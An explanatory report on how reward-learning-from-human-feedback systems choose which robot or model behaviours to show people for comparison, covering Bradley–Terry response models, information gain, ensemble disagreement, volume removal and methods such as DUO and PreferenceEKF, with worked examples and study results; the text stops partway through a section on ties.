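# Choosing Which Behaviours to Show People When Learning Rewards from Their Feedback

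## What is a candidate set, and why does its choice matter?

Reward learning from human feedback is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what people want from their judgements of a system's behaviour. The judgement is usually a comparison, in which a person watches two short videos of a robot, or reads two answers from a chatbot, and picks the better one. The system uses many of these comparisons to fit a *reward model*, a function that predicts how much a person values a behaviour, and then learns to behave in ways that score highly on it. A system usually records far more behaviour than anyone will watch. The few behaviours shown to a person in one request make up a *candidate set*, and a selection rule, sometimes just a random draw, chooses them.

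These methods belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (such as a program that controls a robot) tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. A programmer usually writes the reward function by hand, and can easily reward the wrong thing. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, on the hand-written reward of a standard benchmark, and it earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. They then got it to walk on both legs by answering 200 comparisons themselves.

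### How a robot learns to walk from comparisons

Suppose that nobody has written a reward function for Walker at all, but a person who knows good walking when she sees it has an hour to spare. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, described a loop that later work has largely kept:

1. The agent acts. Its *policy*, a neural network that turns what the robot senses into motor commands, drives the robot around a simulator, and the system records what happens. At first the network's settings are random, so the robot mostly twitches and falls over.
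2. The person judges. She watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, marks a tie, or clicks "can't tell".
3. The system fits the reward model to all the answers so far.
4. The agent trains on the reward model. It practises in the simulator with the predicted reward in place of a programmer's, its policy changes, and the new policy produces new recordings for the person to judge.

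In practice the steps overlap, and the robot keeps practising while the person answers. Repeating the steps matters. When Christiano and colleagues gathered every comparison at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, which could lead to bizarre behaviour. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the same volley went on and on.

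The design is still in use. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) treats the 2017 reward model as the standard one and tests it on simulated walkers. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes the same loop for language models and calls the loop's data collection a critical bottleneck.

### States, behaviours, pools and queries

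A *state* describes the robot's situation at one instant as a list of numbers. For a robot skeleton, these are joint angles and positions, and the list can easily run to 20 numbers or more, according to *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025). An *action* is what the agent does at that instant; for Walker, it applies a torque at each joint. A *behaviour*, or *trajectory*, is a sequence of states and actions. The person usually sees it as a short video, which leaves out some information, such as the torques. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large torques from their test tasks for that reason.

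The *pool* is every behaviour available for feedback at a given moment. Kompatscher and colleagues give 100 to 200 as the typical number for one round of feedback. The candidate set is the handful that the selection rule takes from the pool (two clips, in the loop above). A *query* is the candidate set together with the question about it, such as "which of these is better?"

Not all researchers use these terms this way. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) use "candidate set" for all the instances available for feedback, which this report calls the pool. In *APReL*, which describes a software library for reward learning, Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) use "query" for the set of trajectories alone.

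### From a choice to a reward

A click on the left-hand clip is not yet a reward. To get from one to the other, the system needs a *response model*, an assumption about how likely each answer is if a given reward function is the right one. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Let $R(A)$ be the reward model's prediction for clip $A$, summed over all the time steps in the clip. The probability that the person prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

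$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives clip $A$, in which Walker totters forward, a total of 2, and clip $B$, in which it stands still, a total of 1. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, the probability of choosing $A$ is $7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) \approx 0.73$. Totals of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. A difference of zero gives 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

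To fit the reward model, the system adjusts the predicted rewards to make the person's actual answers as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of each answer's probability. If she picks $A$ in the example, the penalty is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If she picks $B$, it is $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$, and the correction to the model is larger. A tie counts half towards each clip. The system discards "can't tell" answers, so the time she spends on those comparisons does not improve the model.

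The formula assumes that people make mistakes when two behaviours are close in value but hardly ever when they are far apart. Christiano and colleagues thought this too generous, since people also misclick on obvious cases, so they assumed a 10% chance that any given answer is random. This lowers the 0.73 above to 0.71 and caps every prediction at 0.95, however large the gap.

### More pairs than anyone can judge

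A pool of 200 clips contains $200 \times 199 / 2 = 19{,}900$ different pairs. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues took 3 to 5 seconds per query on average, so judging every pair once would take about 17 to 28 hours without a break. Each turn of the loop brings a new pool, so this work would have to be repeated. If each candidate set held three clips instead of two, there would be 1,313,400 possible sets per pool.

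Real experiments collect far fewer answers than this. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human answers for each simulated robot and nearly matched training on the true reward, though each human-feedback result came from a single training run. Lee and colleagues taught new tricks, such as a backflip or waving a leg, with 50 to 200 answers. Even if all 700 answers went to a single pool of 200 clips, they would cover only 3.5% of its pairs.

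Nobody needs all 19,900 answers. If a consistent person prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, she also prefers $A$ to $C$, and a reward model generalises from one clip to similar ones. But as Bıyık and colleagues point out, a choice between two trajectories gives at most one bit of information, the amount in a yes-or-no answer. Putting 200 clips in complete order can take at least 1,246 such answers, even from someone who never makes a mistake. A few hundred answers will therefore leave much of the order unknown, and the choice of queries determines which parts.

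Some choice of what to show is necessary, but how much a careful choice helps is less certain. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a selection rule needed 545 fewer queries than random selection, or about 18 hours of human time at two minutes a query, though the answers were simulated. Christiano and colleagues drew ten pairs of clips for every pair they showed and kept those on which several reward models disagreed most, but on some tasks this did worse than picking at random. Random selection can be hard to beat on easy tasks. Lee and colleagues found that selecting uncertain pairs helped on a four-legged robot but brought no extra gain on Walker.

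### Three demands on a candidate set

With a good candidate set, the question should make sense to the person, she should be able to answer it, and her answer should give the reward model new information.

Most of the mathematics addresses the requirement that a query teach the model something. If the reward model already gives one clip a 95% chance of winning and that clip wins, the penalty is about 0.05 and the model barely changes. Many selection rules therefore favour queries with a high *information gain*, meaning that the answer is expected to greatly reduce uncertainty about the reward function.

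A query is useful only if it gets a usable answer. In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the human judge with a vision-language model (a program that takes in images as well as text). It often gave no preference between clips that looked alike, and answered more often and more accurately when they looked clearly different. Their selection rule therefore multiplies the expected information from a pair by the predicted chance of getting an answer. People may well have trouble with different pairs, but they also find some queries harder than others. In *CRED* (2026), 25 people from a university campus compared robot trajectories, six queries per task, under three methods of producing the queries. They rated CRED's queries easier to evaluate and reported a median workload of 1.83 on a standard questionnaire, against 2.33 and 2.67 for the alternatives. Individual ratings varied widely,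 so the size of the difference should be treated with some caution.

A person can also answer a query quickly and confidently while judging by something other than what the system needs to learn about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give the example of a user who teaches a robot to carry a mug of coffee and pays little attention to how close it comes to a bystander. Their method picks two trajectories that differ in that distance and tells the user to compare them on it. In their user study, choosing queries this way and explaining what to look at each improved the learned reward, and each made the other more effective. So what the system learns from a query depends partly on what the person pays attention to, which the choice of trajectories alone can't guarantee.

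Selection methods address these demands unevenly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) sorts them by six factors: the model's uncertainty, whether the data come from the current policy, and the simplicity, trajectory quality, diversity and cost of the queries. Simplicity and cost concern the person giving feedback, but no separate factor covers whether she understands what the comparison is about. Metz and colleagues do ask that suggested candidates respect the user's "perspective and capacity" as well as improve the model.

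### Many falls and one crawl

The demands conflict most visibly at the start of training. Suppose Walker's first pool holds 200 clips. In 199 of them the robot falls over, and in the other it lands on its front and crawls a little way to the right, which happens to be the direction it should walk in.

Lee and colleagues warn that queries from this stage are "likely difficult for human teachers to judge", and Wu and colleagues likewise find that comparing the "aimless motions" of an untrained policy gives little learning signal. Yet this stage can take up a large share of the comparisons. Christiano and colleagues collected 175 of their 700 robot comparisons, a quarter, from an untrained policy.

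Suppose first that the system draws those 175 pairs at random. The crawl appears in 199 of the 19,900 pairs, or exactly 1%, so the person will see it once or twice on average, and has roughly a one-in-six chance of never seeing it. Every other pair shows two falls, and she has no preference between them. A rule that favours uncertain predictions could make things worse, because the reward model may well put two falls close to 50–50, and the rule would then keep choosing such pairs.

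Showing the crawl every time solves that problem but creates another. People can easily compare a crawl with a fall, and the model learns a lot from their first few answers. Soon it can predict all of these answers, and the remaining pairs that include the crawl only confirm that crawling beats lying still. They contain no evidence on whether walking upright beats crawling. If the agent then trains on this reward model, the next pool may well be full of crawls.

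A more promising comparison for the crawl is a fall in which Walker first stays upright for half a step. The two clips look different, and the answer would help to show whether distance or posture counts for more. But the answer depends on what the person is judging by. The contractors in the 2017 experiments had a written rule for Walker: the joint where its three limbs meet should move to the right, and its height only breaks ties. By that rule, the crawl is better if it went further. Someone without the rule who just wants a robot that walks could reasonably choose the half-step as the better beginning. The two answers push the reward model in opposite directions, and the person's click doesn't record their reason.

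She is also judging only two clips out of 200, so she can't know that the crawl is the only one in which the robot moves forward, or whether another clip shows a proper step. Kompatscher and colleagues criticise the standard pairwise interface for giving users no overview of the behaviours and no say in which ones they compare.

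## Which candidates would teach the model most?

A selection rule can only choose from the behaviours in the pool. If Walker has never taken a step, no rule can show the person one. Improving selection therefore starts with improving the pool, and adding more behaviours doesn't always improve it.

### What the pool leaves out

*Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* (Botros, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) showed this with a simulated car that drives only forwards and cannot turn on the spot. Users judge its route to a fixed goal by length, total jerk (sudden changes in acceleration, which passengers feel as discomfort), peak jerk, and whether it avoids a certain area. Each user weighs these four criteria differently, and the system has to learn the weights from comparisons.

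A common way to build the pool is to draw many sets of weights uniformly at random and compute the best route for each. This tends to give a lopsided pool. Large ranges of weights lead to almost the same route, while elsewhere a small change in the weights gives a very different one, so the pool fills up with near-copies and can miss whole kinds of route. Botros and colleagues instead add routes one at a time. They start with the best route for each objective alone, estimate which user the pool serves worst, add that user's best route, and repeat. "Worst" here means the highest *regret*, which is the extra cost to a user of settling for someone else's best route:

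$$r(w' \mid w) = w \cdot f(s_{w'}) - w \cdot f(s_w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the user's weights, $s_w$ is the best route for those weights, and $f(s)$ lists route $s$'s cost on each objective. In a version with three objectives, adding three routes this way left a median regret of 0.17, compared with 0.23 for ten uniformly drawn routes.

They then tested both kinds of pool in reward learning, with a simulated person who answered ten queries without mistakes. With the uniform pools, learning stalled for some users because the pool contained nothing close to the route they wanted. Learning also stalled with larger uniform pools, and every method learned slightly more slowly when it had more routes to choose from. With the regret-based pools, the system found near-optimal routes whether it picked its queries at random or by a more careful rule.

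This approach only works if someone knows the objectives in advance and can compute the best route for any weights. That is realistic for a route planner but hardly for Walker, where finding the best behaviour for a single reward function takes a full training run.

Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, get a varied pool without that knowledge. They first train a *dynamics model*, a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. A planner then searches for good actions in several rounds. It draws many action sequences at random, predicts where each one leads, scores the results with the current reward model, and draws the next round's sequences close to the best of the last. By the final round the sequences are so similar that a person who saw only those would have to compare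 near-identical clips. So Liu and colleagues save some trajectories from every round, including rejected ones from the early rounds. The pool then ranges from poor behaviour to whatever the reward model currently rates highest, and the robot doesn't have to move to produce it. If the reward model has gone wrong, the clips from the last round will show it and the person can correct it.

In a simple maze, with 60 queries, Liu and colleagues' robot reached the goal in all 16 test runs after 30 training runs. PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues' method, needed 200 training runs to do the same. But Liu and colleagues had already used 1,000 runs to train the dynamics model, compared with 150 for PEBBLE's preliminary phase, so their method needed more runs in total for a single user. About five users would have to share one dynamics model for the totals to be equal. None of their comparisons separates the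 effect of the varied pool from that of the planner. All the queries were answered by a program that made no errors.

### Where several reward models disagree

Once there is a pool, the system needs some way to tell which pairs it can't yet predict. The usual method, *ensemble disagreement*, trains several reward models instead of one:

1. Each model starts from different random settings and trains on the same answers, usually in a different order.
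2. The system draws pairs of clips from the pool, and every model predicts the probability that the person will pick the left-hand clip.
3. The system measures how far the predictions for each pair spread, for example by their variance.
4. The person sees the pairs with the widest spread.

Models with different starting points should make similar predictions where the answers so far show which clip people prefer, and different predictions where they don't. Suppose three models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 that a person will prefer the left-hand clip. The variance is 0.06, and an answer would show that at least one model is some way off. If all three give 0.5, the variance is zero.

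A simpler rule, which averages the predictions and picks the pair closest to 50–50, would choose the second pair. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) object in *DUO* that this mixes up two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more answers can reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is the randomness in the person's own answers, and it remains even when the model is exactly right. A rule that can't tell them apart will tend to pick pairs that the person finds hard to judge. Feng and colleagues concede that in tests with simulated people, who don't get tired, the two rules have performed about equally well.

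Selection by ensemble disagreement, which sometimes did worse than random selection in the 2017 experiments, has also had mixed results elsewhere. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tried it on 12 sets of simulated recordings, including walking robots, mazes and a robot hand that twirls a pen. With the two methods that learned the rewards best overall, it did not beat random selection on average. For one of these methods, a large maze and a set of pen-twirling recordings made by a human operator pulled the average down.

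### Deriving information gain

Disagreement is only a stand-in for information gain, which measures the expected fall in uncertainty directly. The calculation uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the person picks the left-hand clip with probability $p$, the entropy of her answer is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5, about 0.469 bits when $p$ is 0.9 or 0.1, and zero when the answer is certain.

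Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown parameters of the reward function and $y$ for the person's answer to a query. The information gain is the entropy of $\theta$ now, minus its expected entropy after the answer:

$$\text{gain} = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_y[H(\theta \mid y)]$$

Computing it this way would be very slow, because the system would have to update its beliefs about the reward function for each possible answer to each possible query. Zhou and Biyik choose from 150,000 pairs at a time, so they would need 300,000 trial updates before every question.

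There is a way round this. The total uncertainty about $\theta$ and $y$ together is the same whichever of them comes first:

$$H(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_\theta[H(y \mid \theta)] = H(y) + \mathbb{E}_y[H(\theta \mid y)]$$

Moving one term across from each side gives

$$\text{gain} = H(y) - \mathbb{E}_\theta[H(y \mid \theta)]$$

The expected information gain from a question is the entropy of the predicted answer minus the expected entropy of the answer once the reward function is known. Subtracting the second term removes the randomness that would remain even if the system knew exactly what the person values. The system can compute both terms from its predictions alone, without trial updates for each possible answer.

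Suppose good walking depends mostly on either distance or posture, and the two hypotheses are equally likely. For each pair of clips, the table gives the probability of choosing the first clip under each hypothesis and the resulting entropies in bits.

| Pair | If distance counts | If posture counts | Entropy of the predicted answer | Expected entropy once the reward is known | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
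| Crawl or half-step | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Two similar falls | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half-step or immediate fall | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0 |

The first two pairs look equally unpredictable, since the average prediction is 0.5 for both, but only the first pair's answer will help decide between the hypotheses. The third pair is easy to judge, and its answer won't help decide between them either.

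The original formula gives the same result. Two equally likely hypotheses amount to 1 bit of uncertainty. If the person picks the crawl, the probability that distance counts rises to 0.9, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. If she picks the half-step, the probability of the other hypothesis rises to 0.9. Either way, the uncertainty falls by 0.531 bits. Her answer would remove the full bit if the response model did not allow for a 10% chance that she picks the "wrong" clip.

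Information gain and disagreement often favour the same pairs, but they can differ a good deal. Suppose two hypotheses predict 0.6 and 0.4 for one pair, and 0.99 and 0.79 for another. Both spreads are 0.2, but the gain is 0.029 bits for the first pair and 0.089 for the second. The second pair has the larger gain because the first hypothesis nearly rules out one of the answers, so that answer would be strong evidence against it. The difference is larger if disagreement depends only on which clip each model favours, as in Zhou and Biyik's definition. Predictions of 0.51 and 0.49 then count as complete disagreement, even though the gain is only about 0.0003 bits.

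In practice there are far more than two hypotheses. The system draws $M$ plausible reward functions, gets a prediction $p_m$ from each, and computes

$$\text{gain} \approx H\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Everything here depends on the response model. If people make different errors from the ones it assumes, the calculated gain will be wrong too.

### Parameters that change nothing

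The pair with predictions of 0.99 and 0.79 also shows a problem with information gain. Both hypotheses give the same clip the higher reward. They could be the same reward function at two scales, since multiplying every reward by about 3.5 turns a prediction of 0.79 into one of 0.99, and then the best way to walk would be identical under both. Yet this query has three times the information gain of the other one, where the hypotheses disagree about which clip is better.

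*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection in general form. Choosing queries by information gain means trying to learn every parameter of the reward function, as if all were equally important. But some parameters only affect a few unusual trajectories, and many different settings lead to the same behaviour. Queries that distinguish between such settings take as much human time as any others and do little to improve the robot's behaviour.

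One response is to ask only about differences that would be costly to get wrong. Ellis and colleagues describe a rule that Wilde, Kulić and Smith proposed in 2020. The rule considers pairs of plausible reward functions, $a$ and $b$, and finds the best trajectory for each, $\xi_a$ and $\xi_b$. It then works out how much reward the robot would lose by following the wrong one, in both directions:

$$P(a)\,P(b)\,\big[R_a(\xi_a) - R_a(\xi_b) + R_b(\xi_b) - R_b(\xi_a)\big]$$

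The person sees the two trajectories for which this total is highest. Suppose the best trajectory for distance earns 10 when the reward is for distance and 2 when it is for posture, while the best trajectory for posture earns 3 and 9 respectively. The total in brackets is $(10 - 3) + (9 - 2) = 14$. Two reward functions that share a best trajectory would score zero even if they differed in a hundred parameters, so the rule would never choose them for a query.

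According to Ellis and colleagues, this rule finds the best trajectory faster than information gain does. It has the familiar drawback of needing a quick way to find the best trajectory for any reward function. It also offers no particular advantage to someone who wants a reward model that ranks ordinary trajectories correctly.

Ellis and colleagues therefore let the designer say what it means for two reward functions to be alike. The designer supplies a score, $f$, which is high when two reward functions agree in the way that matters. The system then picks the query after which the remaining plausible reward functions should agree most:

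$$\max_Q \; \mathbb{E}_{y}\, \mathbb{E}_{w, w' \mid y}\big[f(R_w, R_{w'})\big]$$

The true reward function is unknown, so the method treats each plausible one in turn as the true one. If $f$ measures ranking and all the remaining reward functions would rank the trajectories in the same order, no more questions are needed, even if the parameters are still uncertain. Information gain is a special case of this formula, with a score based on how precisely the parameters are known.

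They tried three versions of $f$. One checks whether two reward functions predict the same answers to a set of comparisons, and another checks whether they rank a set of trajectories the same way. The third is an existing distance measure, EPIC, which ignores differences that have no effect on the best policy. In one test, a simulated robot arm learned where to hold a spoon for a patient. The system asked about one make of arm, but the designers wanted a reward function for another. All three versions beat information gain on every measure in this test. The versions they could apply to artificial data and to Reddit comments also beat it on every measure there. The largest improvement they reported was 85%.

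In all three tests, the system had to learn in one setting and use the result in another. Unlike information gain, the new criteria used examples from the second setting, which probably explains part of their advantage. It is less clear how much they would help if the robot learned and acted in the same setting. The tests also used simulated answers, and the reward functions had few parameters. Ellis and colleagues leave the extension to large neural networks for future work.

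### Repeated questions and outdated behaviour

In practice, the system usually picks a batch of queries rather than one at a time, because retraining after every answer would keep the person waiting. But the ten highest-ranked pairs may amount to the same question, for example if each one compares the crawl with a similar fall.

A second problem is that the pool may contain recorded behaviour from weeks of training, including much that the robot no longer does. Feng and colleagues argue that queries about such behaviour are often wasted, because the policy learns from rewards in the situations it currently gets into. A more accurate reward in other situations doesn't help with its next step of learning.

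Their method, DUO, filters the pool in three stages.

The first stage favours trajectories that the current policy might have produced. For each recording $\tau$, the system adds up the log probabilities that the policy would now take the same actions:

$$O(\tau) = \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

It then samples trajectories in proportion to how many standard deviations they lie above the average. Trajectories below the average are never selected. An older trajectory can still be selected if the current policy would act in much the same way.

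The second stage cuts the sampled trajectories into short clips, pairs them at random, and compares three reward models' predictions for each pair. It drops every pair for which all three predict the same preferred clip and ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest prediction. Feng and colleagues consider this gap a better measure than variance when there are so few models.

The third stage removes near-duplicates by comparing pairs of clips on predicted reward. Selecting for variety in the robot's movement could fill the batch with falls, because there are many different ways to fall over. For each pair, DUO lists how much more reward one clip is predicted to earn than the other at every time step. A standard clustering algorithm groups pairs with similar lists, and the person sees one pair from each cluster. The number of clusters depends on the data, so a repetitive batch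 leads to fewer questions.

Feng and colleagues tested DUO on seven simulated tasks, with five training runs each, against five earlier methods. It did best on five of the seven. On the task with a running robot called Cheetah, it came slightly behind QPA, which also favours recent behaviour. On the task where a robot arm opens a door, every method reached a similar success rate, but DUO learned faster and used about 2,760 queries. The others used almost their whole budget, which Feng and colleagues give as 4,000 queries in one place and 5,000 in another, so DUO used somewhere between 31% and 45% fewer. With 1,000 queries, a four-legged robot learned to walk nearly as well as one trained on the true reward.

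DUO asks fewer questions at a time, so it spreads them over more of the training, which helps by itself. When Feng and colleagues spread out the other methods' questions on the four-legged robot, all of those methods improved, though DUO stayed ahead. Removing any one of DUO's three filters made the results worse.

The evidence from people is much more limited. One person, who already knew the task, answered 150 queries for DUO and 150 for PEBBLE to teach the four-legged robot to wave a hind leg. The robot trained with DUO succeeded in all ten trials, while the one trained with PEBBLE could hardly stand. But Lee and colleagues had taught leg-waving with PEBBLE using at most 200 answers, so the failure may be partly due to one unlucky run.

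Preferring current behaviour also has a drawback. If Walker's only crawl came from an unlikely series of actions, its score could fall below the average and DUO would never show it. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) give a reason to worry about this. They studied which rewards a system most needs when it can get only a few, using labels on single states instead of comparisons. The most valuable rewards guided the agent along the best trajectories or helped it recover after leaving them. The researchers also found that picking states uniformly at random could work surprisingly well when rarely visited states were important. An untrained policy rarely gets near the best trajectories, so the rewards that help it improve now may differ from those it will need later.

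### Information gain with a neural network

To estimate information gain, the system needs a good sample of plausible reward functions. This is easy if the reward is a weighted sum of a few features and hard if it is a neural network with thousands of parameters. An ensemble provides one sample per trained model, and typically has no more than five models.

Zhou and Biyik's method, PreferenceEKF, can draw as many samples as needed from a single network. It relies on the observation that a network usually needs far fewer adjustable quantities than it has parameters. The method works as follows:

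1. The system trains the network on eight labelled comparisons and records how its parameters change along the way.
2. From these records it works out 200 directions that capture the changes. From then on, it only adjusts the network along these directions.
3. It keeps a best estimate of the position along each direction, together with the uncertainty of that estimate and how the uncertainties are related.
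4. It draws 100 plausible positions, turns each one into a complete reward model, and uses their predictions to find the query with the highest information gain.
5. When the answer arrives, it updates the estimate with an extended Kalman filter, a method that engineers have long used to track moving objects from noisy measurements. A surprising answer shifts the estimate further than an expected one.

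Using only 200 directions makes the third step practical. The connections between the network's two hidden layers alone have 4,096 parameters, and a table relating each of these to every other would need nearly 17 million entries. The table for 200 directions needs 40,000. The filter also updates on each new answer without reprocessing the old ones, which made training about five times as fast as with an ensemble.

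Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with four other ways to represent uncertainty, using 60 queries on each of their 12 tasks. They ran every method twice, once choosing queries by information gain and once choosing them at random. The score reflects how well the reward model predicted the answers to other comparisons over the course of learning, and the table shows how much choosing queries by information gain added to the score.

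| Method | Gain over random queries | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation (a bell curve around the trained parameters) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo (slow, thorough sampling of the last layer) | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout (one network with random parts switched off) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

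For PreferenceEKF the difference is tiny and could easily be chance, and Zhou and Biyik conclude that information gain performs on par with random selection. PreferenceEKF still beat the ensemble by 0.05 when both chose their queries by information gain, so it would apparently have led by about 0.04 even with random queries. Nearly all of its advantage came from learning more from each answer rather than from asking better questions. The ensemble, which learned less from each answer, benefited most from choosing queries carefully.

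Information gain still produced better reward models than the alternatives. Disagreement came second overall, and choosing the pairs with the least predictable answers came last. But when Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the reward models from each of the five methods, the policies performed about equally well.

Simulated people gave the answers in all of these comparisons. Zhou and Biyik also ran the five methods on preferences that other researchers had collected from crowd workers. None of the methods predicted these well, and none did better with chosen queries than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the workers wanted different things, which a model of one person's preferences can't capture.

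## When is a comparison too hard to answer reliably?

A system that chooses comparisons whose answers it can't predict will often choose pairs of clips that a person can't tell apart. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to learn how fast its passenger wants it to merge, when any speed from 20 to 30 mph is equally likely. If the car asks whether she would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 mph, a correct answer would rule out half the possible speeds, but she can't feel a difference of 0.2 mph. If she has to choose, she will guess, and a system that treats her guess as a real preference will rule out the wrong half about as often as the right one.

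The Bradley–Terry response model allows for mistakes when people compare clips of similar value, but those mistakes still waste answers. Suppose the true totals of two clips differ by 0.1. Under the model, about 52 or 53 of every 100 answers will be right. If the reward model starts from a 50–50 prediction, a wrong answer moves it as far as a right one in the opposite direction, so the 100 answers have about the same effect as 5 correct ones. With a difference of 2, about 88 answers will be right, and they have the effect of 76 correct ones. The data don't show which answers are wrong, and with only a few hundred answers, the mistakes have little chance to cancel out.

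*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often comparisons are too hard to answer, using a simulated person who refuses to compare clips of similar value. On four tasks, a method that chooses queries by ensemble disagreement got answers to only 13% to 32% of its queries. The other three methods got a larger share answered on every task.

### Volume removal

The question about merging speeds is typical of *volume removal*, a selection rule that was popular in robotics. It gives each plausible reward function a weight equal to its probability. When an answer arrives, the system multiplies each weight by the probability that the reward function gave to that answer, so the weights shrink. Volume removal picks the query that should shrink their total the most:

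$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}_y\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[1 - P(y \mid \theta)\big]$$

For two clips, this comes to $2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$, where $\bar{p}$ is the average predicted probability that the person picks the left clip. The score reaches its maximum of 0.5 when $\bar{p}$ is 0.5.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved that two identical clips reach this maximum. Whatever the person values, she is equally likely to pick either one, so $\bar{p}$ is exactly 0.5 and the system learns nothing about her values from her answer.

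The two hypotheses about Walker (distance or posture) show where the rule fails. Each starts with a weight of 0.5, and the table shows the weights after the person picks the first clip.

| Pair | Weight of distance | Weight of posture | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl or half-step | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.531 bits |
| Two similar falls | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 bits |

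Both pairs remove half the total weight, the maximum possible, but only the ratio between the weights matters. If she picks the crawl, distance becomes nine times as probable as posture. If she picks one of the falls, the two stay equally probable, and rescaling the weights to add up to 1 restores the original 0.5 and 0.5. Volume removal gives both pairs the same score because it measures the shrinkage before rescaling. Information gain measures uncertainty after rescaling, so it gives them different scores.

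Volume removal still worked fairly well in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the search for queries, which tends to settle on a reasonably good pair before it finds the highest-scoring pair, which is useless.

### Testing the two rules

Bıyık and colleagues compared the rules on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, a car on a highway (Driver), a robot that throws an object into baskets (Tosser) and a robot arm that reaches past an obstacle (Fetch). For each task they drew 100 reward functions at random and had simulated people answer queries from a pool of 500,000, both with and without an "About Equal" button. The table gives their reported average number of wrong answers per run, with the number of "About Equal" answers in brackets.

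| Task | Information gain | Volume removal | Information gain, with button | Volume removal, with button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control problem | 2.8 | 6.0 | 1.1 (6.3) | 2.8 (11.4) |
| Driver | 3.5 | 5.3 | 1.7 (9.0) | 2.2 (11.0) |
| Tosser | 3.3 | 5.6 | 1.3 (8.8) | 2.0 (10.7) |
| Fetch | 3.5 | 5.1 | 1.6 (9.1) | 2.1 (11.3) |

Without the button, information gain led to 31% to 53% fewer wrong answers than volume removal. It also learned the reward function in fewer queries on all four tasks. But its error rate was only slightly lower than that of random queries, so the table is mostly evidence that volume removal produces unusually hard questions, and weaker evidence that information gain produces unusually easy ones.

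Both rules were then tested on people, 15 for Driver and Tosser and 12 for a physical Fetch robot. Each participant answered 15 queries from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each query. After every query, they rated how easy it was to choose on a scale from 1 to 7 and said whether they could tell the clips apart.

Participants found the information-gain queries easier on all three tasks. Volume removal produced more pairs that they couldn't tell apart, and the difference was statistically significant for Driver and Tosser. At the end, for Driver and Tosser, participants watched the best behaviour according to each learned reward function and significantly preferred the one from information gain. They didn't do this for the physical robot because the behaviours would have taken too long to compute.

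This is decent but limited evidence that information gain beats volume removal with real people. Nobody knew the participants' true reward functions, so the study could measure how easy the queries felt but not how many answers were wrong. Participants also had to pick one of the two clips, so the evidence for the benefits of "About Equal" comes only from simulations. They first ranked the relevant features, described in plain language, to help them answer consistently. People who haven't done this may well find the same queries harder. The 2020 article presents the same comparison, so it doesn't add a second test.

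In a separate study, 15 people taught the Fetch robot with one demonstration and 15 volume-removal queries. One participant found it "tricky to understand" what they were being asked and wanted the robot to point out, for example, which trajectory avoided a collision better. Bıyık and colleagues blame volume removal for this, but the comment sounds more like a complaint about not knowing what to look for than about identical clips.

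### Equally good, alike or in conflict

Two clips can be hard to compare because they are equally good, look alike, or are each better in a different way. A response model based only on the difference in total reward treats these cases the same way. Ties, skips and confidence ratings work differently in each case.

Suppose Walker crawls two metres in one clip and takes a single upright step in the other, and the person considers these equally good. She can see the difference perfectly well. Here "about equal" is a real answer, because it shows how much crawling is worth one step. Bıyık and colleagues add it to the response model with a threshold $\delta$, the smallest difference in reward that a person notices:

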